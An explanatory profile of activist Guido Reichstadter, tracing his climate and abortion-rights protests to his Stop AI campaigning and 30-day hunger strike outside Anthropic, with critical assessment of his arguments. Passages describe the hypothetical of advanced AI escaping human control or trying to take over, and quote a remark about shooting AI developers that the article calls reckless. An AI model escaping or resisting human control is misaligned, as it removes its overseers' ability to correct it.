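# Guido Reichstadter's move from climate and abortion-rights protest to Stop AI activism

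## Who is Guido Reichstadter, and what did he protest about before AI?

Guido Reichstadter is an American activist from Miami who used to own a jewellery business. He campaigns for a permanent ban on the most advanced kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 he co-founded Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in September 2025 he fasted for 30 days outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. Before protesting about AI, he went on hunger strike over climate change in April 2022. That June, aged 42, he protested in defence of abortion rights by locking himself by the neck to a fence outside the US Supreme Court and, later in the month, by spending a night on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C.

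Stop AI wants to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all of them. It wants the ban because of the extinction risk from AI, which is the possibility that everyone dies because advanced AI escapes human control or someone misuses it. Morgan (2026), who profiled Reichstadter for the online magazine UnHerd, explains the loss of control with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone instructs a powerful AGI to maximise the number of paperclips in existence and it does so even if that means eliminating human beings.

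Stop AI uses civil disobedience, which means openly and nonviolently breaking a law for a cause and accepting the legal consequences. Reichstadter was using it well before the group existed.

### Background

Most of what is known about his early life comes from an interview he gave in May 2026 to Democracy Now!, an American news programme. He grew up in a conservative evangelical Christian household, which he says is partly why he joined the Marines straight out of high school. At university he read about the history of American intervention abroad and came to reject it. In 2003, as a Marine reservist, he refused to deploy to Iraq. As he remembers it, he told his superiors that they could release him or jail him, but "you can't force me to do what's wrong." He left the service. He gave this account more than twenty years later, but if it is accurate, he was already openly breaking rules and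 inviting punishment at about 23.

Reichstadter studied maths and physics, according to Fox News' *DC bridge protester reveals reason behind his 24-hour occupation*, and then worked as a jeweller. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) describes a 20-year career that Reichstadter put on hold for his AI activism. DCist (2022) reported that in June 2022 he gave his occupation as contractor and said he could rearrange his work to make time for protest. He has two children, and that summer he repeatedly named his daughter, then 12, as his reason for protesting.

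### The hunger strike and the fence

In April 2022 Reichstadter stopped eating for 14 days to demand that Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports the demand, and Morgan adds that he fasted outside the mayor's offices. Both accounts were written at least three years after the strike, and each covers it in one sentence before turning to his AI protests. Neither reports how Levine Cava responded or whether Reichstadter had planned in advance to fast for two weeks, so the result of the protest is unknown. It is the least documented of the three protests and the only one that broke no obvious law.

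By the time he reached Washington, Reichstadter had turned to protesting for abortion rights. In May 2022 someone leaked a draft opinion in which the Supreme Court's conservative majority overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. The case, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, concerned abortion restrictions in Mississippi, but a decision like the draft would let any state outlaw the procedure. Reichstadter later told the news site Insider that after the leak he would wake up "gasping for air" at the thought of his daughter's future (Dawson, *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court*).

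On Monday 6 June 2022, after the draft ruling had become public but some weeks before the final ruling, he jumped the barricades outside the Supreme Court and fastened himself by the neck to the security fence. Reports differ on whether he used a metal chain (Euronews, *An abortion rights activist chains himself to the SCOTUS fence*, 2022) or a heavy U-shaped bicycle lock (Cyprus Mail, 2022). He may well have used both, since Petrizzo's *Abortion Rights Activist Chains Himself to Fence Outside SCOTUS* (2022) describes him "chaining and locking himself" to the barrier.

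He stayed there for about 15 minutes, chanting "Overturn Roe? Hell no!" while a group of anti-abortion marchers shouted back that abortion was murder. Then police cut him loose with bolt cutters and handcuffed him. He had held up a green bandana printed with the web address of an abortion-rights group, probably Rise Up 4 Abortion Rights, which Dawson reports he had worked with. In a video the group released, he called the action a "first step", "kind of like throwing down the gauntlet", and asked the majority of Americans who support abortion rights to give up passivity for nonviolent resistance. Max Suarez, a 19-year-old who had recently befriended him, told Petrizzo that it was an act of civil disobedience and said "I can't say never" about locking himself to the gates too.

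### The Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge

The Court overturned *Roe* in its *Dobbs* ruling on the morning of Friday 24 June 2022. By then, Reichstadter was sleeping outside the court building some nights. That morning he climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge, which carries South Capitol Street over the Anacostia River about a mile from the court. As many as 77,000 commuters cross the bridge on a normal day.

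It is not quite clear whether he climbed because of the ruling or in expectation of it. DCist and NBC4 Washington's *Pro-Abortion-Rights Protester Slept on Frederick Douglass Bridge* put the climb after the announcement. Fox News' *Washington, D.C., man climbs bridge to protest Supreme Court* (2022) says he started at around 10 am. But Dawson, who interviewed him while he was still up there, reports that he started at 9:30 and heard the decision from the top. He also told Dawson that he had acted out of a "very, very, very strong emotional reaction" to the ruling, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier time. People already expected the ruling because of the leak, so he could easily have gone up that morning to be in place. Washingtonian's *DC’s “Bridge Guy” Speaks!* (2026) ties the climb to the leak itself, but reports from the day of the ruling clearly place him on the arch that day.

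The climb took about 15 minutes, and he called it easy. He told Dawson that the designers seemed to have trusted people to have the sense to stay off the arches, but he "knew they had to be climbed." Reports of the height range from 70 feet, given by Fox News in 2022, to 168 feet, given by most reporters when he climbed again in 2026. At the top he flew a long green banner, let off green smoke and waved a yellow flag with a drawing of a uterus and the words "Don't tread on my uterus". American abortion-rights protesters had adopted green from the Latin American movement, which had recently won much of what it wanted.

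The city closed the bridge in both directions. In *Frederick Douglas Memorial Bridge Temporarily Shut Down* (2022), its transport department, DDOT, advised drivers to find other routes and expect moderate delays. Emergency crews inflated a large air cushion on the roadway in case he fell. He had no food, and his only bottle of water had rolled off the arch as soon as he got there. He said the police would not give it back.

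He streamed live video from his phone for hours, including nearly four hours in one sitting. DCist put his audience in the tens of thousands. He talked about Latin American politics and the science fiction of Ursula K. Le Guin, and took questions from Washington residents. They asked about the weather, which he said was really nice, and how he meant to get down, which he said he didn't know. One viewer offered to bring him a canned margarita. Another, a local activist, suggested a lawyer and told him what to do when the police arrested him. Someone else begged him to stop talking because he was dehydrating himself. By evening his voice was hoarse. He slept on a flat stretch of the arch, wrapped in the green banner against the cold. In the morning he posted that he could climb down through a hatch at any time, but that his batteries still had some charge.

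His reasons were mainly personal. "I'm up here for my daughter," he said in the first video, and he asked why millions of other parents were not in the streets. He predicted that women would die. He said he would rather be at home with his daughter, drinking lemonade and petting some cats.

Reichstadter demanded that Congress protect access to abortion in federal law. Hundreds of people were already demonstrating outside the Supreme Court that day, but he thought it would do little good. In a video that DCist quoted, he called for more than holding up a sign for an hour or two and then going home. He wanted crowds to occupy Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles without violence and stay there, "bringing the function of government and the economy to a halt", until the country's leaders gave way. "This is what gives you a bargaining position," he said. On Twitter he urged people to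 shut things down "day after day after day" until their rights were safe.

Seen this way, he used both the climb and the lock on the fence to promote something much larger. Each time, he put himself in some physical danger at or near a place associated with the institution he blamed, and used video to ask strangers to take risks of their own. The April hunger strike also involved physical risk and a named target, the mayor. He presumably wanted publicity for that too, but neither later account mentions a broadcast or an appeal for others to join him.

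### The descent, the sentence and the reactions

He came down on Saturday 25 June, probably in the early afternoon. NBC4 Washington and Fox News both report that he descended in the afternoon, and NTD reports that the bridge reopened at about 2 pm. DCist puts the descent in mid-morning, but it also gives a total of 28 hours, and both cannot be right if he went up on Friday morning. In a last broadcast before leaving, he quoted an 1857 speech by Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist after whom the bridge is named: "Power concedes nothing without a demand." Four years later he told Washingtonian that local community leaders had talked him into coming down by telling him that he had "really fucked up the traffic."

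Police arrested him, and fire department medics treated him. He was charged with unlawful entry, failure to obey an officer, and "crowding, obstructing or incommoding", a District offence that covers blocking a public way. He was still in jail on Monday, when about a dozen supporters gathered outside the D.C. Superior Court with green bandanas and smoke bombs, chanting "Free Guido!" The court ordered his release that day.

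The Washington Times (2026) found in court records that Reichstadter received a 90-day suspended sentence, a $50 fine and 18 months' probation for unlawful entry. He would go to jail only if he broke the court's conditions. This was a light penalty for closing a major bridge for more than a day, and it is unlikely to have discouraged him.

Public reaction was mixed. Opponents of abortion mocked him on Twitter and celebrated their victory, while some people who seemed to share his view of the ruling were angry about the traffic. Others cheered him on. Devona Smith, who had travelled from Hawaii to protest, told DCist that her father had joined a street demonstration for the first time after seeing the climb. Reichstadter was hoping for that sort of effect, but one man in Hawaii and a dozen people at a courthouse fell far short of a general shutdown of four cities.

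Press coverage was wide and fairly lenient, given that he had blocked a commuter route. Dawson and DCist quoted him at length on his daughter and on his theory of protest. Fox News called the climb a "stunt" but also printed his appeal for people to join him. The city's transport department spoke only about safety, telling DCist that it was planning permanent measures to improve security at the bridge. He still managed to climb the bridge again on 1 May 2026, barefoot, to protest against the war in Iran and against AI, and stayed for five days. WTOP's *Florida man faces charges after ending multiday protest* lists the same three charges as in 2022.

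In his last video from the arch in 2022, Reichstadter said this was "just the beginning" and promised that, once out of jail, he would start an organisation devoted to "highly disruptive, outrageous, nonviolent, illegal, civil disobedience" to win back abortion rights across the country. Two years later he helped start an organisation that used civil disobedience to try to stop AI instead.

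## Why did he turn to AI, and what does he want?

Reichstadter turned to AI because he thinks companies are trying to build something that they will not be able to control and that could kill everyone, including his children. He wants a worldwide ban on AGI and superintelligence.

He told Morgan that he first worried in college that very powerful AI could seriously harm people. The fear became more concrete with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, five months after he came down from the bridge in Washington. If he remembers correctly, he already had the worry during his climate and abortion protests but did not yet act on it. Reports of his 2022 protests do not seem to mention AI, so the college part of the story rests on his later recollection.

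He seems to have changed his priorities without renouncing either of his earlier causes. During the Anthropic fast, he cited his climate hunger strike as useful experience, as Wilkins reported in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. He also kept going to other people's demonstrations. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, told The San Francisco Standard that she met him in 2025 at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science for more than 40 years and later became his co-defendant, met him at a protest in support of Palestine. Both women then took up AI activism, so he may have gone partly to recruit.

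Reports disagree about when he moved to San Francisco. Zhou gives 2022, while Morgan writes that he first came in 2024. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, also says "around 2024". The later date is much more likely, since it matches the founding of Stop AI. Zhou's 2022 may be the year ChatGPT alarmed him. He left two teenage children in Miami, and he told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he was away from them because he wanted to guarantee them a future. He had given much the same reason for his 2022 protest on a bridge.

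### The argument for stopping now

He set out his case in a statement that supporters posted on the forum LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. Together with his interviews, it comes to roughly this:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that exceed people in every important respect.
2. None of them has a practical plan for controlling such a system.
3. Experts warn that it could kill everyone.
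4. The race to build it must therefore stop now, before it passes a point of no return.
5. Everyone who understands the danger has a duty to help stop it, without violence.

The companies hardly deny that they are trying to build AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Sceptics have doubted that they can succeed, and Zhou quotes the scientist Gary Marcus as saying that today's advanced AI doesn't work very well. That objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because models have improved a great deal since. Marcus also allowed that a future AI might be dangerous if it were clever enough to outwit people. According to Wilkins, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has predicted AGI as early as 2027 or 2028, though people who sell AI have a reason to talk up its prospects.

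Reichstadter told Wilkins that no company has "any practical roadmap for how to control that power". The companies would answer that they do a great deal of safety research, and Anthropic says it has emphasised this work alongside its commercial products. But in August 2025 Anthropic reported that, despite its safeguards, criminals had used its AI model, Claude, for large-scale hacking and extortion against 17 organisations, as Zhou notes. Reichstadter expects that someone will also find a way round the safeguards on any model that can design biological weapons. Such cases involve people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control, but they show how hard it is to make a model behave as its developer intends. Reichstadter therefore exaggerates when he says the companies have no idea what to do, but he is right that they have no proven method.

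Stop AI goes further and holds that controlling AGI is impossible. Its October 2024 press release put the probability of AGI causing human extinction above 99%, on the grounds that nobody can prove an AGI will never develop a goal that is lethal to people. Remmelt Ellen, another organiser, defended the figure in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). He argued that the hardware AGI runs on needs conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures. Whatever goals the AGI has, he argued, components that are better at getting themselves copied become more common. Over time they would change the environment in ways that suit them, and no control system could catch every harmful effect.

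Ellen admits that the press release makes a leap when it treats a lack of proof that AGI is safe as proof that it is deadly. His own argument depends heavily on the words "over a long enough period". If an AGI had a constant 1% chance each year of wiping out humanity, the chance of extinction within *n* years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 10% after a decade and passes 99% only after about 460 years. If people got steadily better at controlling the AGI, the total might never come near 99%. Ellen denies that they could, but that is the point in dispute. One reader warned that only a fringe minority of experts believe the figure, even among those who worry about AI, and that Stop AI would look like "an easily dismissible crank". Ellen broadly accepted the criticism.

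Reichstadter's argument is stronger when he appeals to experts. He and Sorgen both cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI. They could also cite a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, which makes it awkward for the company to call the danger imaginary.

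In a July press release that lists Reichstadter as a co-founder, Stop AI (2025) says that 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of extinction from AGI at 19%. That appears to be the mean answer to one question in the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was 10%. Even that is a frightening number for people to give about their own field, but it does not show that they want the work to stop, and the 2023 statement said only that the risk should be a priority.

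Anthropic's public case is mostly about whether the race should stop now. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, the company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than less careful ones. Its defenders also speak of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good example. If that is right, and Anthropic alone halted, the race would continue without its most careful competitor.

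Reichstadter partly anticipates this. He wants Anthropic to stop and to use its resources to help end the global race through international negotiations. His third demand was that Amodei explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives. Critics also doubt that Anthropic has set much of an example. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the company as having shifted from cautious research towards commercial work for Amazon and the military. Any company can also say that its rivals would carry on without it, and that reasoning keeps a race going even when nobody in it likes where it is heading.

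Still, he has not shown that if one company stopped, the others would too. Other protesters make a demand that avoids this problem. Michaël Trazzi, who began a fast outside Google DeepMind in London days after Reichstadter began his, asked DeepMind to halt if other companies did the same. Sloan, who joined a march in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race, describes a similar demand that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do so. A company can agree to that without giving anything up in advance, so it is a better answer to Anthropic than a call to stop at once, even for someone who ultimately wants a permanent ban.

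Stopping AI would also mean giving up its potential benefits. Amodei has said that human-level AI could relieve mass poverty and cure most mental illness. Stop AI replies that no benefit is worth having without proof that the system will stay safe forever. Hardly any technology could meet that standard, but few technologies other than AI could kill everyone if they proved unsafe.

Reichstadter told Zhou that he wants the world's superpowers to agree to prohibit advanced AI, and that nobody knows how long such an agreement would take. This is his best reason for urgency, because if nobody knows how long AGI will take either, it makes sense to start negotiating early. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law.

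Reichstadter also sees acting as a duty. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he said he couldn't live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster". Asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on extinction risk, was not on hunger strike too, he said that people can find many reasons not to do things. But a person can accept every warning about AI and still think that lobbying or technical research will do more good than going to jail.

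Weiss-Blatt also objects that talk of imminent doom can push anxious people towards violence. She points out that in September 2024, the month of Stop AI's early blockades, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution in proportion to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He didn't tell anyone to do it, and his own protests have been nonviolent, but it was a reckless thing for the co-founder of a nonviolent group to publish.

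### Did he ever say when?

Reichstadter does not appear to have given a date or range of years for AGI or for extinction. He told Zhou that no one can predict when the first AGI will appear, and that the breakthrough might already be in the mind of an engineer at Anthropic. In December 2025 KQED quoted him as saying that the companies were pushing humanity towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". The day before his arrest that month, he posted that the days left to end the race were "dwindling rapidly", which seems to be the closest he has come to a forecast.

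People around him were more specific. Kaufmyn, who spoke at the same press conference in November 2025, said there was a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and that her co-defendants believed this too. Reichstadter doesn't seem to have said this himself. The first of those years has now passed, but this doesn't refute her, because a risk can be credible even if the event never happens.

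The group's documents lean towards short timelines. In its July 2025 press release, Stop AI said that the danger "might well be imminent", though it also cited Hinton's much looser estimate of a 50% chance that AI tries to take over within five to twenty years. In an undated proposal, written no earlier than December 2024, Stop AI wrote of "predicting that AGI will arrive in the next year or two". It admitted that this may be wrong, but argued that people lose little by preparing too early and everything by preparing too late. That is a fair argument for caution, but it would apply equally in any year, so it isn't evidence of when AGI will come. Ellen had already written that "AGI in a year" made no sense to him.

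### Stop AI and Pause AI

Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician from Seattle, through Pause AI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, had started the group in Utrecht in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to frontier AI development until it can be done safely. Reichstadter and Kirchner agreed that the danger called for civil disobedience, but Pause AI requires its members to obey the law.

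Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI US, says "I kicked them out" in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Pause AI gave Transformer a gentler account for *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, saying that Reichstadter and Kirchner founded Stop AI because Pause AI's leaders did not allow them to take illegal direct action. Both accounts can be true. Transformer traces Stop AI to an informal "No AGI" hashtag and names only Reichstadter and Kirchner as founders. The podcast Consistently Candid, in *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, adds Ellen, and the July 2025 press release adds Derek Allen. Weiss-Blatt cites a report that the group had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers.

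The groups split over tactics, but they also have different goals. Reichstadter said that Stop AI considers superintelligence "inherently too dangerous" ever to build, while Pause AI would allow it once someone can build it safely. A scientific breakthrough in controlling AI could therefore satisfy Pause AI, at least in principle, but not Stop AI, which thinks no such breakthrough is possible. Stop AI's proposal would even require members of a new federal AI agency to believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

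Stop AI's proposal goes far beyond banning AGI. The group wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. It also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The proposal would at first forbid any neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about as many as GPT-4's, and later lower the limit to 10¹². The lower limit would probably forbid nearly every useful neural network, since an ordinary laptop can perform 10¹² operations in seconds, although the proposal says it would leave room for narrower tools. Stop AI seems to have confused total computation with a computer's speed, because the proposal compares the limit with the operations per second of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.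 It is unclear how much of this Reichstadter wrote or would defend. In interviews he calls only for a ban on AGI and superintelligence.

Pause AI tries to build public pressure through lawful marches and meetings with politicians. Elmore says it vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Stop AI's plan relied far more on a handful of people. The group claimed in a press release that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Once arrested, the protesters would plead necessity, arguing that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. If they won, they hoped to keep blocking doors legally. Ellen, more modestly, thought a blockade could make the group "a thorn in OpenAI's side" while many other communities did the rest.

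Stop AI was also much ruder than Pause AI. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and called a speaker with a role at Anthropic a murderer. Pause AI has also criticized effective altruism, but several of its leaders come from that movement.

### The children of Birmingham

Reichstadter took most of his methods from older movements. In 2022 he had already urged people to study civil resistance, and Stop AI's proposal names Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for its roadblocks, as a model. It credits the group with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain with the support of far less than 1% of the population. But Labour had already promised to end new licences when it won the 2024 election, and the proposal gives no evidence that the roadblocks caused the change.

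It also cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that peaceful campaigns nearly always succeed once 3.5% of a country's population actively participates. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth studied attempts to bring down governments, which is a different task from banning a technology in several rival countries at once.

His favourite example seems to be the children's march of May 1963. Thousands of Black schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, walked out of class to march against segregation, and the police turned dogs and fire hoses on them. In his "Day 16" interview, Reichstadter said that 5,000 of them were arrested, that they changed how the whole country saw the issue, and that this "led directly to the introduction" of the Civil Rights Act. His number is probably high, as many accounts put the arrests at two or three thousand.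 His claim about the bill is better supported, since President Kennedy proposed it the following month. It became law only in July 1964, after the March on Washington, Kennedy's assassination and a long fight in the Senate.

The comparison has some merit. In one city, children too young to vote filled the jails and helped put a law before Congress, against the advice of many adults who shared their aims. Their example understandably appeals to a man who thinks that politely asking AI companies to stop has failed.

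But Birmingham had thousands of people ready to go to jail, backed by churches and an experienced national movement, while Stop AI has had a few. About 20 members came to a press conference just before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last* (2026). Lawful protests have grown faster, though their crowds are still small compared with Birmingham's. A London march in February 2026 drew around 300 people and was the largest protest ever held solely about AI risk, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. That July, hundreds marched past AI offices in San Francisco, as Hunter reported in *Photos* (2026).

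The marchers in Birmingham were also fighting a visible wrong, which shops in the city could begin to right by serving Black customers at their lunch counters. Extinction from AI is a prediction, and no shopkeeper or mayor can prevent it. Most importantly, police violence in Birmingham was shown on national television and won support for the protesters. In San Francisco, the police have cut Stop AI's chains with bolt cutters and taken people to jail, which is unlikely to shock many people. A hunger strike partly gets around this problem, because the protester's suffering doesn't depend on what the police do.

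## What happened in the hunger strike outside Anthropic, and did it work?

In September 2025, Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing advanced AI. If it refused, he wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him and explain why. Journalists covered the hunger strike widely, and it inspired two men to begin their own fasts in London. But Amodei never replied, and there is little evidence that anyone at an AI company acted differently because of the strike.

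### Thirty days on Howard Street

Reports of when the hunger strike began range from 31 August to 2 September. Reichstadter ate his last meal on 31 August, and The San Francisco Standard reports that he began protesting outside Anthropic the next day. But SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* puts the eighth day on a Tuesday, which must have been 9 September, so the first day would have been 2 September. Zhou also reports that Reichstadter delivered a letter for Amodei on 2 September, which Reichstadter said he did on the first day. Monday 1 September was Labor Day, so he may have started counting when people returned to work.

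Reichstadter brought a folding chair and an A-frame sign, put up other signs around him warning about AI, and counted the days on a blackboard. He took only water, electrolytes and vitamins. By the eighth day he was sitting hunched in a wheeled walker with a seat, drinking a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. The next day he told Wilkins that he was "holding up okay", although by then his body was burning fat for energy. His 2022 climate fast had lasted 14 days, so from the middle of September he was fasting for longer than he had before.

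He described three demands to The San Francisco Standard. He made two of the company:

- stop endangering lives by developing AI;
- use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations.

He made the other of Amodei personally:

- explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives.

In his public statement, he also asked Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to repair the harm they had already done and to make sure society knew about the danger. In the letter, which he left with the security guard in the lobby, he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to end the race. He asked for a meeting only if Amodei was unwilling to do so. "He owes me an explanation, to my face," he told Wilkins.

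Gazetteer SF later described the demands a little differently, saying Reichstadter wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development. This is probably a loose summary, because Amodei had already acknowledged the risk in 2023, when he signed the statement on extinction.

Reichstadter said he would fast indefinitely until Amodei agreed to see him. A meeting would have taken perhaps an hour, but it would also have given other people a reason to go on hunger strike, which may be why Amodei stayed away. Anthropic had made no public response by the middle of September, and Reichstadter had still heard nothing from Amodei when he gave up after 30 days, on about 30 September or 1 October. He told Gazetteer SF in 2026 that his "body was beginning to shut down".

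### Why Anthropic?

Many people who worry about AI consider Anthropic more careful than its rivals, and Wilkins thought it might look like an odd target. Amodei had called AGI a "marketing term". Reichstadter replied that Anthropic's leaders did not act as if they were afraid. The company had grown enormously since launching Claude in 2023 and had just raised about $13 billion. He told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic was building something its own chief executive "acknowledges puts my life at risk".

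Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, made a fuller case for protesting outside Anthropic in a LessWrong comment a few hours before starting his own fast in London. He agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company, and that at first glance it made more sense to protest outside the most reckless one. But he thought a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more argument at Anthropic, because so many of its employees care about safety. He gave the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He believed the main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from its safety-minded staff and from Amazon, one of its investors.

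Trazzi also thought Amodei had more to lose by treating a protester badly. Amodei had recently said on a podcast that he had spoken publicly about the risks more than any other head of an AI company, so he would look inconsistent if he acted against the strike. For much the same reason, Trazzi thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Members of Stop AI had already chained themselves to OpenAI's doors, and Trazzi expected that OpenAI would have removed Reichstadter sooner.

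Reichstadter may not have had all of this in mind, but he clearly hoped to reach Anthropic's employees. During the fast he told another striker the biblical story in which Abraham persuades God to spare the city of Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. (In Genesis there turn out not to be ten, and God destroys the city.)

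Trazzi's reasoning makes sense for a single protest. But if activists always go where people are most likely to listen, they put the most pressure on companies that already take the danger seriously and leave the others alone.

### The fasts in London

Trazzi predicted that the strike at Anthropic would probably lead to others outside other labs. Days after Reichstadter began, Trazzi started his own protest outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Reichstadter told Wilkins that they had not coordinated the protests in advance, but Trazzi said he would probably not have been there without Reichstadter's example.

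Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop immediately, and his statement doesn't make this conditional on what other companies do, although the San Francisco Standard wrote that he was asking for the same thing as Trazzi.

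Trazzi ended his fast on Thursday 11 September, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet, who had reportedly planned to fast for one to three weeks, continued. That Saturday he and Reichstadter spoke by video call while a reporter watched. Reichstadter advised him on what to take while fasting, and Sheremet told Reichstadter to keep going.

### The objections

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who shared the strikers' worries. One user on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the fast seemed closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post about it to the forum's moderators. The user argued that a hunger strike can either attract public attention, because the hardship shows that the striker is serious, or force the target to give in. In the user's view, one man was plainly not going to force Anthropic to do anything.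 He would not attract much attention either, the user thought, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue, Anthropic was not even the most famous AI company, and the news would mostly reach people who already agreed with him. The user also objected that the striker was hurting himself and encouraging others to do the same.

Another user replied that effective altruists are much too quick to assume that protests fail. After reviewing the evidence on large nonviolent protests, this user was about 90% confident that they work, but admitted that hunger strikes might be too different for that evidence to apply. This is an important caveat, since little can be inferred about one man's hunger strike from evidence about crowds.

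Mikhail Samin, who also fears that AI will kill everyone, made a more detailed objection on LessWrong. He praised the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He argued that hunger strikes can be powerful when the demand is just, the strikers have supporters and a sound strategy, and the target will either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought no AI company would realistically halt its work because a few outsiders had stopped eating. He also thought the public would learn from a fast only that somebody was very frightened, when people needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. Without that explanation, the strikers could easily make the idea look more eccentric.

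Samin spoke to Reichstadter before the fast and wasn't convinced that Reichstadter had any reasonable account of how it would help. It seemed to him that Reichstadter simply felt it was the proper thing to do in an emergency. Samin called this "vibe-protesting" and asked people not to risk their lives for it.

Reichstadter's own words somewhat support that impression. In his statement he wrote, "Let us act as if this emergency is real." With that line he tells people how to behave, but not what will happen if they do. A person can have a duty to try even when success is unlikely, but if the duty is to warn people, it still matters whether they listen. Samin was right to ask for a plan, particularly from someone who was risking his health.

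Trazzi replied that the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter. He said DeepMind might accept his own demand, given what Hassabis had said about safety. He was also getting attention. Business Insider had already published two articles, he had given three interviews in 24 hours, and employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support. He suggested that he and Samin look back at the end of the year to see who was right.

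Samin was not satisfied, because he thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the big AI companies would agree to stop unless the US government told them to, and that asking Hassabis to lobby for government action would be more useful. Another reader thought the demand was clever because the other companies would never agree. DeepMind could therefore accept it without having to stop, and campaigners would have a public promise to point to. Samin said he would somewhat change his mind if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message.

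Readers also discussed whether the strikers were prepared to die. One had told Trazzi in person that DeepMind should ignore him either way, because the threat was empty if he wasn't prepared to die, and his death would only deprive the cause of someone useful if he was. By this reader's account, Trazzi answered that other people might act if he did. Another reader wrote that they would willingly die to reduce the risk of human extinction by even a small percentage. Someone else worried that suicidal people would use such reasoning to justify their deaths instead of getting help.

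This is a serious problem for anyone who fasts to force a company to act. Reichstadter said he would continue until Amodei met him, but Amodei did not, and Reichstadter eventually ended the strike. It is less of a problem for someone who fasts to get attention, because reporters will cover the strike whether or not the striker means to die.

### Press coverage and its effects

The critics were right that the fast would not force Anthropic to do anything. Trazzi had hoped for a meeting with its leaders, but none took place, although OpenAI might well have been no more welcoming. He had also expected staff to argue among themselves if security guards removed Reichstadter, but Anthropic seems to have let Reichstadter stay for a month. Ignoring him was probably the company's safest course, because either a reply or an eviction would have made news. If any employees argued on his behalf, they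 had no visible effect on the company.

News of the hunger strike reached beyond people who already agreed, contrary to what the forum critic expected. *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026), Trazzi's post introducing his 22-minute documentary about the protest, lists coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. San Francisco news outlets wrote about Reichstadter at length. Some reporters also explained why he was afraid, which Samin had said a fast could not do by itself. SFGATE described his worries about biological weapons and about AI gradually displacing people from governments and other institutions.

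Stop AI gained little from the publicity, however. In 2026, Gazetteer SF called Reichstadter arguably the best-known activist associated with the group, but found that Stop AI was still struggling to gain support in San Francisco and had a "meager online presence". Reporters had been interested in Reichstadter's fast, and few of their readers seem to have joined any group afterward.

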